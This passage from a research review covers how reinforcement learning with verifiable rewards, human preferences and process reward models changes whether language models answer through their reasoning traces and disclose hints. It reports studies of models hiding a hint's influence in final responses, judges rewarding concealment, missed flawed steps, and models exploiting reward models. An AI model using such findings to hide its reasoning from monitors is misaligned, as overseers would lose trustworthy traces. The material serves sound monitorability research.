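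The attention figures are weak evidence for bypass, though. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so more attention to the prompt tends to leave less for the trace. The measure also sums attention over all the trace's tokens, so a shorter trace tends to receive less even if the model uses it just as much.

To test the worry more directly, the researchers replaced a trace's conclusion with a different one and checked whether the answer changed to match, using the draft reliance and draft-answer consistency measures. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher g-mean² scores also scored better on these measures for most of the five datasets. In the smaller model, g-mean² agreed with these measures on competition mathematics but less consistently on general questions.

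This partly addresses the worry for Qwen3-4B, because disclosure and dependence on the trace seem to have risen together. But a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the original traces for three of the datasets, so those tests measure whether a model follows a trace it didn't write. Draft reliance is also weak evidence on its own. The researchers attribute the gains to lower entropy and attention to the prompt rather than to stronger dependence on the trace, which is hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen3-4B.

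### Falling disclosure on mathematics

Jia and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems from DAPO-Math-17K, with no hints and no planted way to cheat, and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems with wrong answers added as hints. Under standard RL, when the model followed a hint, it became less likely to disclose the hint in its reasoning trace as training went on. This held whether they counted only explicit disclosures or implicit ones too. The data and reward did not make this decline unavoidable, because a modified training method that used the same ones kept disclosure high while the model followed hints at a similar rate.

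Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict, and some have at least partial tests behind them.

The training data may be one factor. In the Harvard study, mathematics was the only domain whose scores fell after the early peak, so one would expect a mathematics-only run to give the worst result. The Harvard researchers tested the effect of data directly, but only in their own two models. Problem difficulty may also matter, if many of the DAPO-Math problems were hard for Qwen2.5-7B.

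Jia and colleagues also allowed responses of up to 10,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 in the main Harvard runs. The Harvard researchers found lower monitorability when they raised their limit.

The two groups also used different measures. Jia and colleagues calculated disclosure only among responses that followed a hint, while g-mean² also accounts for chance matches and the monitor's false alarms. A model could improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Scoring the same checkpoints both ways would show whether the difference in measures explains the conflicting results.

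Finally, the Harvard models were already reasoning models, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was an ordinary chat model. An experiment on puzzles suggests that this difference matters.

### Tasks that don't need a trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rule-based checkers, such as geometry problems, small sudokus and rotating a grid of numbers. They measured two properties of the model's reasoning traces before and after training.

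The first measure, causal importance, measures how much the probability of the model's final answer when the trace is cut after each token differs from its probability after the full trace. Here p(k) is the probability of that answer after the first k of T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

Causal importance = average over k of JS( p(k), p(T) )

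The second, sufficiency, is the share of cases in which a separate model gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together. The researchers remove the stated answer from the trace before this test.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means cutting the trace made little difference to the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

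A low score might merely mean that the model could answer without its trace, so Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models scored about five points higher on average than the ones that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that the model had learned some tasks without needing its trace, and kept writing one because the format required it.

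The traces a model started with made a large difference. Tasks with higher causal importance before training tended to have higher causal importance afterwards (correlation 0.40), and the same was true of sufficiency (0.62). Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Before RL, they trained the model to imitate a few worked traces from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with the final answers left out.

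| Worked traces before RL | Causal importance after RL | Sufficiency after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy improved too, from about 0.3 without worked traces to between 0.5 and 0.63 with larger numbers of them. The reward was the same in every run, so the difference came from the starting model. This supports the view that RL on answers keeps a model reasoning in text if it already reasons usefully. The starting model could also plausibly explain why the Harvard study conflicts with Jia and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this directly because they ran no hint tests.

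A trace can also become more useful while the model relies on it less. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write about a photograph's quality and then score it. The reward depended on how close the score was to the average human rating. To test whether the score followed the image or the trace, the researchers replaced each trace with one that the same model had written about a different image. They then measured how well the new scores correlated with human ratings of the image shown and of the image the trace described, where a correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

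| Model | Match with the image shown | Match with the image in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 7B before RL | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B after RL | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 32B before RL | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B after RL | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, both models scored whatever image the trace described. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly scored the image it was given, while the larger model used both the image and the trace. Even so, training improved the 7B model's traces. When the untrained 7B model received them, its match with human ratings rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

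This experiment compares the same models before and after training, so it is some of the clearest evidence that a sound reward can shift models towards answering directly instead of through their stated reasoning. However, even before training, replacing the traces with filler hardly lowered accuracy, so the models had never needed their traces, although they did follow misleading ones. Judging a photograph also takes little step-by-step work, and the shift may be smaller on problems that need more.

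### Correct answers and correct reasoning

Researchers also debate whether verifiable rewards improve the reasoning in traces or only the answers. The debate began with results on Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with RL scored higher than their starting models at small K but often lower at large K. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't teach it new ones.

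Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that Pass@K counts lucky guesses. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an output only if its trace is also correct. For n samples, of which c have a correct answer and d have both a correct answer and a correct trace:

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

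CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) ÷ C(n, K)

They also offered a proof that GRPO favours correct traces. Let p be the share of traces that are correct, α the chance of a correct answer after a correct trace, β the chance after an incorrect one, and σ the spread of rewards. In a large group of outputs, the average advantages are:

Correct trace: (1 − p) × (α − β) ÷ σ

Incorrect trace: −p × (α − β) ÷ σ

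If 40% of traces are correct, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, a correct trace has an average advantage of about +0.72 and an incorrect one about −0.48. Correct traces therefore become more common, and the same happens whenever α is greater than β.

That condition is an assumption, and a bypass can break it. If the model takes its answer straight from the prompt, a correct trace may make a correct answer no more likely. Then α equals β, and the reward does not favor correct reasoning. The condition can also hold when the trace has no influence on the answer. If the same internal computation produces both the answer and a matching trace, correct traces will accompany correct answers and training will reinforce them, so better traces are not evidence of the mediated route.

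Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL on mathematics, using a small DeepSeek model to judge the traces. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, the trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that included physics. In a separate training run, the share of correct answers with correct traces rose from the first training steps. But even when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly every time, the judge found flaws in a substantial fraction of its traces.

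All of this depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways and measured how often three judges still approved them. The last column shows results for the judge that Wen and colleagues used.

| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
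| One number in the middle of the trace | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges detected the changed number. The two larger judges mainly rejected wrong answers, and did so less often when the trace agreed with the wrong answer. Some of the changed numbers may have looked like harmless slips, but a judge that checked the mathematics should not have preferred the solutions with more errors.

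Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the metric adds little for newer models. At K = 64, Pass@K exceeded CoT-Pass@K by 19.7 points on average for the Qwen2.5 generation and by 4.1 points for newer Qwen and Gemma models. The main judge approved 62% of the older models' correct answers and 95% of the newer models', so the judges are responding to something, but it is unclear what. This uncertainty weakens the AIME result but doesn't overturn it.

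Other evidence is mixed. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes a manual check in which most correct answers rested on valid reasoning, especially at large K. This counts against lucky guesses as the explanation for the Pass@K results. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) finds that RL made the steps of school mathematics solutions more consistent with each other, but cautions that an argument with consistent steps can still be invalid. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changed which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

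### Disclosure in released models

Open-weight reasoning models trained at least partly with RL differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint's role in their answers. *Lie to Me* tested 12 of these models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

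Model size explained little of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, acknowledged 56.3% and 81.0% of hints, respectively. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints based on unauthorised access to the answers and 77.7% of those about the grading system, but 53.9% of those from a professor. They acknowledged only 35.5% of hints based on the claim that the model had given the same answer before.

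These rates are hard to compare with those from other studies. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints in 74.8% of cases here, but in 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The newer hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model itself may have changed. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The models also differ in data, architecture and several stages of training, so the figures can't show how much any reward contributed.

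Where models disclosed a hint varied even more than how often they disclosed it overall. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a user who saw only the final response would see no sign that the hint played a part.

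## Preferences over final responses

A program can check a sum, but it cannot judge the quality of an essay plan or a piece of advice. For tasks that a program cannot check, developers usually have people, or a model trained to imitate their judgements, compare finished responses. They then reward the model being trained for producing the kind of response that is preferred. The judge often sees only the text meant for the user, but training still changes the hidden reasoning trace, as it does with other rewards on the answer.

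### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r. For two responses A₁ and A₂ to a prompt P, the difference between the scores should predict the preference:

Probability that A₁ wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(P, A₁) − r(P, A₂)))

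Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.41 means a 60% chance. Reinforcement learning then raises the average score while a penalty, with strength β, keeps the model close to a reference model:

Objective = E[r(P, A)] − β × KL divergence from the reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. It gives each output an implicit score f, which is positive if the model now finds the output more likely than the reference model does:

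f(output) = β × log( π(output | P) ÷ π_ref(output | P) )

Loss = −log( 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(f(preferred) − f(rejected))) )

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, say that DPO is stable and needs little compute, but that a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't adapt as the model changes. Some developers therefore sample new pairs between rounds of training.

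### What the judge sees and what the update changes

| Set-up | The judge reads | The update changes |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Response | Response |
| Hidden trace | Response | Trace and response |
| Working written into the response | Working and answer | Working and answer |

Chat models often write their reasoning into the response. When they do, the judge scores that reasoning directly, so its content affects the reward.

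Bhaskar, Ye and Chen explain in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) that when the trace is hidden, the objective differs from verifiable-reward RL only in the grader. A reward model's score replaces the check against a known answer, and GRPO still applies that score to every token of the trace.

DPO also reaches the trace, because the implicit score of an output with trace C and response A is a sum of two parts:

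f(C, A) = β × log( π(C | P) ÷ π_ref(C | P) ) + β × log( π(A | P, C) ÷ π_ref(A | P, C) )

The loss depends only on the total, so a model can lower it either by making the preferred trace more likely or by making the preferred response more likely regardless of what the trace contains.

### How approval could favour the direct route

People may prefer responses that agree with them or read smoothly. If a prompt contains the user's opinion, the model can earn approval by repeating it, much as it can with the professor's guess. Yan and Hewitt simulated such biases by rewarding long responses and a particular company's model. Many chat requests also need little step-by-step computation, so a model can often respond well without using its trace. If the response includes the working, the model may also lose approval by admitting that an opinion or a leaked answer influenced its answer.

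A judge that sees only the final response can't reward a misleading trace. A model's reward wouldn't drop if it wrote in its hidden trace that it planned to flatter the user. In *Lie to Me*, traces mentioned hints far more often than final responses did. This fits the argument, but the difference may also be partly because final responses are usually shorter.

The RLHF objective shows that both arguments can be right. For a hidden trace, its best possible solution is:

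π(C, A | P) = π_ref(C, A | P) × e^(r(P, A) ÷ β) ÷ constant

The multiplier depends only on the response, so outputs with the same response have the same mix of traces as in the reference model. After any given trace, however, responses shift towards those the judge prefers.

As an illustration, suppose a user states an opinion, and half of the reference model's traces argue for it and half against. The response follows the trace 90% of the time. Judges prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, and β is 0.1. The best solution then multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^10, or about 58:

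| | Reference model | Best solution |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that argue against the user | 50% | 11% |
| Agreement after such a trace | 10% | 87% |
| Agreement after a supporting trace | 90% | 99.8% |
| Agreeing responses that follow an opposing trace | 10% | 10% |

The trace has lost most of its influence. Replacing an opposing trace with a supporting one used to raise agreement by 80 percentage points and now raises it by 13. But the last row is unchanged, so the objective has not favoured more misleading traces for the same response.

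In practice, training does not fully reach this solution, and rewarding outputs can also change how traces read. The formula also applies when a program checks the answer, but then the reward favours the correct response, which useful reasoning also tends to reach.

### Learning to think from judgements of the response

Researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University tested the hidden-trace design in *Thinking LLMs* (2024). Their method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), prompts a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to write down its thoughts before responding. The model samples eight outputs for each instruction. A judge model scores only the responses, and the best and worst outputs, including their thoughts, form a preference pair for DPO. The researchers repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new instructions each time, and trained a second copy the same way but without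 thoughts.

At first, thinking made the responses worse. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, for the version that asked for a draft and an evaluation of it:

| Round | Without thoughts | With thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 37.6% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 45.2% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 50.8% |

The headline gain of 4.1 points compares each model's best round, and after four rounds the gap was 2.4 points. Still, the model with thoughts overtook the one without them, even though nothing rewarded the thoughts directly. This suggests that judging only the responses can teach a model to write useful traces.

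The thoughts also shrank over the four rounds, by 61% with a general prompt and by 30% with the prompt that asked for a draft. The ranking penalised long responses, but the researchers gave the model no target for its thoughts. Shorter thoughts could mean that the model relied on them less, or that it had dropped padding.

One published example suggests that the final response draws on the thought. Asked for the smallest breed of dog, the model drafted an answer about Chihuahuas, then wrote that it could add interesting facts to make the response more engaging. The final response added that exceptional specimens reach "a mere" 25 cm, which is taller than the average range of 15–23 cm it had just given. The plan to be engaging seems to have carried over into the response and made it less accurate.

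The benefit did not extend to mathematics. On GSM8K, with an instruction to output only the number, the original model scored 69.7%, a model trained without thoughts scored 51.3%, and the TPO models scored lower still. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics, so the result reflects the data more than preferences in general.

Bhaskar and colleagues extended the idea to online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new outputs as it trains. They trained on about 7,500 real user prompts, scored the outputs with a reward model fitted to human preferences, and paired every run with one that produced no trace. On three chat benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 with traces and 35.8 without, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.2 with traces and 31.8 without. But both models did slightly worse with traces on a general knowledge test.

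Here the traces grew longer during training, at least in the run for which the researchers plotted length, which used a base Llama model. In the best model, the traces began as mostly linear plans and later listed the user's constraints, grouped ideas and returned to earlier parts of the plan. Models without traces exploited weaknesses in the reward by overusing surface features such as bullet lists, while models with traces used subtler tricks such as engagement bait.

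Bhaskar and colleagues also found that responses improved when they allowed the model a longer trace, which is some evidence that the model answers through its reasoning. But an average improvement doesn't show what determined any particular response. Neither study replaced a trained model's trace with a different one to see whether the response changed with it.

### When the judge reads the explanation

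Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied responses that include the model's reasoning. In their main task, Math Book, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered algebra questions. The prompt contained a set of solved problems, including the question itself, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In the other task, BiasQA, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

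Off-the-shelf reward models scored correct Math Book answers above wrong ones, but gave lower scores to correct answers in which the language model admitted using the solutions. A model could therefore score highest by using the solution without saying so.

The researchers first left the language model unchanged, sampled up to 16 responses per question and kept the one that a 27-billion-parameter reward model scored highest. Going from 1 to 16 samples raised Math Book accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the share of responses that admitted using the solutions from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the accuracy gain must have come from picking better answers in general, because the advantage from having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. BiasQA gives clearer evidence of growing concealment. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the effect of naming the profession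 grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Next, Ferreira and colleagues used the reward models to choose pairs for DPO. They also tried giving the reward models causal information. For each response, they generated another without the solution or the profession in the prompt. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response disclosing that the model had used the forbidden information, before the reward model scored it. A stricter version added the sentence only if the original answer was also the correct or stereotyped one.

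The table shows the share of explanations counted as unfaithful, using the majority answer from 16 samples. An explanation counted as unfaithful if the answer matched the forbidden cue only when the cue was present and the explanation omitted the cue's influence.

| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| DPO, 8B reward model | 34.0% | 9.8% |
| with added admission | 33.6% | 2.4% |
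| with stricter version | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| DPO, 27B reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| with added admission | 35.2% | 7.5% |
| with stricter version | 32.5% | 11.7% |

Ordinary DPO made the problem worse in three of the four cases and reduced it in the fourth, BiasQA with the smaller reward model. The effect therefore depends on which responses the reward model scores highly. The causal information reduced the problem sharply on BiasQA but barely on Math Book.

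The difference probably arises because the added sentence appears mostly when the model would have got the algebra wrong without the solution. If the judge still prefers a correct answer with an admission to a wrong answer without one, the model still does better by using the solution. On BiasQA neither pronoun is correct, so a small penalty can change which response the judge prefers.

These results concern whether the model discloses the solution's influence more than whether that influence passed through its stated reasoning, because the solution could have affected the answer either way. Ferreira and colleagues show that, in both cases, a judge reading the explanation can reward the model for not mentioning an influence.

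### Older evidence from chat models

The claim that RLHF weakens the link between trace and answer goes back to models from 2022 to 2024. Paul and colleagues found that answers of instruction-tuned models, which learn from example responses, generally depended more on the trace than those of RLHF-trained chat models. They suggested that human feedback might discourage faithful reasoning. These are some of their indirect effects (through the trace) and direct effects (from the question), in percentage points, with traces written by GPT-4:

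| Model | Training label | StrategyQA indirect | StrategyQA direct | GSM8K indirect | GSM8K direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Pretraining only | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | RLHF | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Stable Vicuna-13B | RLHF | 3.5 | 2.5 | 45.1 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT | RLHF | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | Instruction tuning | 31.6 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
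| GPT-3.5-Instruct | Both | 26.1 | 27.3 | 62.6 | 14.7 |

The two Llama models fit the claim well, since they share a base and the chat version depends far less on the trace. But the chat version's developers also fine-tuned it on example responses, so RLHF isn't the only difference between the two. On GSM8K, ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna depended heavily on the trace. GPT-3.5-Instruct, one of the main examples of instruction tuning, had RLHF as well. The remaining models differ in size, data and developer, and the table can't separate those differences from the effect of the reward.

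Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, came closer to a controlled test. They compared three stages of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and that version after DPO. On six arithmetic and logic tasks, they corrupted the stated reasoning and measured the change in accuracy. Separately, they kept the reasoning fixed and reworded the instructions or added a wrong suggestion from the user.

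*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) later analysed the same three models with a relative measure, which divides each change by the largest possible change. This matters because a model that gets few answers right has little accuracy to lose.

| Stage | Effect of working | Effect of instructions | Relative effect of working | Relative effect of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
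| Base | 0.204 | 0.111 | 39.9% | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.179 | 0.156 | 32.4% | 39.4% |
| After DPO | 0.138 | 0.066 | 30.1% | 19.7% |

Both papers conclude that DPO weakened the influence of the model's stated reasoning on its answer. On the relative measure, the drop is only 2.3 points, and it comes entirely from multiplication, where the effect fell from 92.3% to 60.0% and was no longer statistically significant. Across the other five tasks, the average rose from about 20% to 24%.

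The influence of the instructions roughly halved on both measures. If preference training had taught this model to follow the user's suggestions directly, that influence should have grown. A result from one small model is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that preference training always favours the direct route from instructions to answer.

### No controlled comparison with verifiable rewards

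Fu, Bao and colleagues argue that RL with verifiable rewards makes a model's answers depend more on its stated reasoning, while RLHF makes them depend less on it. They describe QwQ-32B as trained almost entirely with verifiable rewards. On five of six tasks, corrupting its reasoning changed its answers, but a wrong suggestion did not. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat showed this pattern on two of six. The models come from different years and the tasks differed slightly, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The paper's controlled runs with verifiable rewards used Qwen models, while its preference results came from Mistral.

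The other half of the claim is also disputed. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed arguments into the traces of 12 open reasoning models, then checked whether the reasoning or answer changed and whether the output stayed coherent. Within model families, adding verifiable-reward RL after supervised fine-tuning sometimes made models less faithful by this standard. Those comparisons did not include a matching model trained on preferences.

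The closest direct comparison is *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, in which Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics, using either DPO on preference pairs or GRPO with rewards for format and correct answers. At 14 billion parameters, a judge model rated the GRPO version's reasoning at 0.75 and the DPO version's at 0.58, with almost equal accuracy. But the two methods used different training examples and different numbers of passes through the data. The judge rated the reasoning's coherence and correctness, and the other faithfulness measure compared it with a reference explanation, so neither tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

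Apparently no one has run a controlled comparison of how the two rewards affect whether a model answers through its stated reasoning. Such a comparison would require training copies of one model on the same prompts, with a preference model scoring the final responses in one run and a program checking them in the other. The reasoning traces would then be swapped.

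## Process supervision

Most rewards described so far depend on what the model writes after its reasoning. Process supervision scores the reasoning steps themselves, so it is the most direct way to shape what a trace contains. It is less clear whether scoring the steps also changes how much the model relies on the trace when it answers.

### Where step labels come from

A process reward model (PRM) is a network that scores each step of a solution. Developers usually train it on steps with labels such as "correct" or "incorrect". The labels come from people, automatic rollouts or another model.

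In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the rest counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

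Rollouts can label a solution step without annotators. The model finishes the solution several times from that step, and the label depends on how many of these continuations reach the known answer. Pan and colleagues distinguish a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds, from a soft label, which is the success rate. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75.

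However, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model can reach a correct answer from an incorrect step. This is especially likely when the model can get the answer without its stated reasoning. Suppose a prompt contains the problem 84 ÷ 7 × 3 and a professor's correct guess of 36, and the trace begins "84 divided by 7 is 13". A model that copies the guess will answer 36 in most continuations, so the false step gets a high label.

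A judge model can instead grade each step against written criteria. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step must be correct, easy to verify, consistent with earlier steps and a sensible direction for solving the problem. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier that reads ordinary prose, using labels based on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Both approaches judge the text of a step without checking whether the model used that step to reach its answer.

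Penalising a model for what its trace reveals differs from grading steps for validity and can make traces less informative. A validity grader has no reason to mark "the professor guessed 39" as wrong, because it is true.

### From step scores to credit

Uesato and colleagues' process reward model (PRM) predicts the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and the probability of "correct" is the step's score. Developers can then add the scores, multiply them or take the lowest.

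For example, suppose the problem is 84 ÷ 7 × 3 − 6 + 10, which equals 40, and the model writes:

1. 84 ÷ 7 = 12
2. 12 × 3 = 36
3. 36 − 6 = 32
4. 32 + 10 = 42

Step 3 is wrong, and step 4 follows correctly from it. Suppose the PRM gives these steps scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.80. The table compares this solution with a correct one and with a padded version of itself:

| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum |
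|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct steps, each scoring 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| The solution above | 2.75 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| The solution above plus two harmless remarks, each scoring 0.95 | 4.65 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

When a solution's reward is the sum of its step scores, adding two harmless remarks can be enough to rank a wrong solution above a correct one. Pan and colleagues call this weakness credit assignment bias and cite a method, PURE, that avoids it by using the minimum step score instead. Multiplying the scores also discourages padding, but it penalises long solutions even when every step is good. For example, 20 steps that each score 0.95 have a product of about 0.36.

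Reinforcement learning also needs a rule for how much credit each step gets. In the next table, each correct calculation has a step reward of +1 and the mistake has a reward of −1. The table compares four ways to assign credit, before the output is compared with others.

| Step | Step reward | Answer only | Sum of this and later steps | Minimum of this and later steps | First-error credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
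| 84 ÷ 7 = 12 | +1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 12 × 3 = 36 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 36 − 6 = 32 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 32 + 10 = 42 | +1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

Answer-only grading gives the correct steps and the mistake the same credit. Summing gives the mistake a credit of 0, because the valid step after it cancels the penalty. If the last step also counted as wrong, as under Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule, the mistake's credit would fall to −2. Taking the minimum penalizes the mistake but also the two correct steps before it.

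*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces first-error credit in a method called Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). If the final answer is correct, every step earns a credit of 1. If it is wrong, a process reward model (PRM) finds the first mistake, and the steps before it earn partial credit, which the researchers set at 0.5.

VPPO calculates each step's advantage by subtracting the group's average credit from the step's credit. Suppose the model samples one correct output and three like the example, with steps of equal length. Under answer-only grading, the average is 0.25, so every step of the wrong outputs has an advantage of −0.25 (leaving out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards). Under first-error credit, the average is about 0.44, so the two correct steps in each wrong output have an advantage of +0.06 and the last two have −0.44. If all four outputs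 were wrong, answer-only grading would provide no signal, but first-error credit would still give the correct steps +0.25 and the others −0.25.

VPPO ignores mistakes in the reasoning when the final answer is right. Suppose the prompt included a correct guess of 40, and the model wrote the same false third step but answered 40. Every step would earn full credit, even though the mismatch between the false step and the correct answer suggests that the model bypassed its stated reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) instead proposes scoring individual sentences when the answer is right and giving every token the same answer reward when it is wrong. Unsupported reasoning can then lose credit even if it precedes a correct answer.

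### Early results on reasoning errors

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They measured final-answer error and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong reasoning step.

Some models learned by imitating human-written solutions, which the researchers count as process-based feedback. Others learned from their own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or using a reward model. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right, whereas a process reward model (PRM) learns from the annotators' step labels.

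| Training | Selection method | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |
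| Human-written solutions, then RL with outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then RL with PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The first two rows have similar final-answer errors, but the model trained only on right answers made more reasoning errors. In one example, it reached the correct answer of 12 face masks after writing that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". The trace error rates are imprecise because annotators checked only 200 problems per model. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

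The outcome reward model did almost as well as the PRM. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar effect in a grader that reasons before judging, which got better at checking individual steps when it was rewarded only for correct verdicts on the final answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. That condition would no longer hold if a model had a leaked answer or an accurate hint, since it could then reach the right answer despite wrong steps.

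In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps and used them to train a process reward model (PRM). Their system, which used the PRM to choose among sampled solutions, solved 78% of a representative subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and clearly outperformed outcome supervision. They did not use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result doesn't show how step rewards change a model's reasoning.

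OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* argued that the method "directly rewards the model for following an aligned chain-of-thought". "Following" could mean writing steps that people approve of, or relying on those steps to answer. The reward depends directly only on what the model writes. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning.

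### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

Recent experiments with step rewards mostly measure accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared VPPO with answer-only GRPO and two other ways of using a PRM or a similar grader. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Answer plus average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
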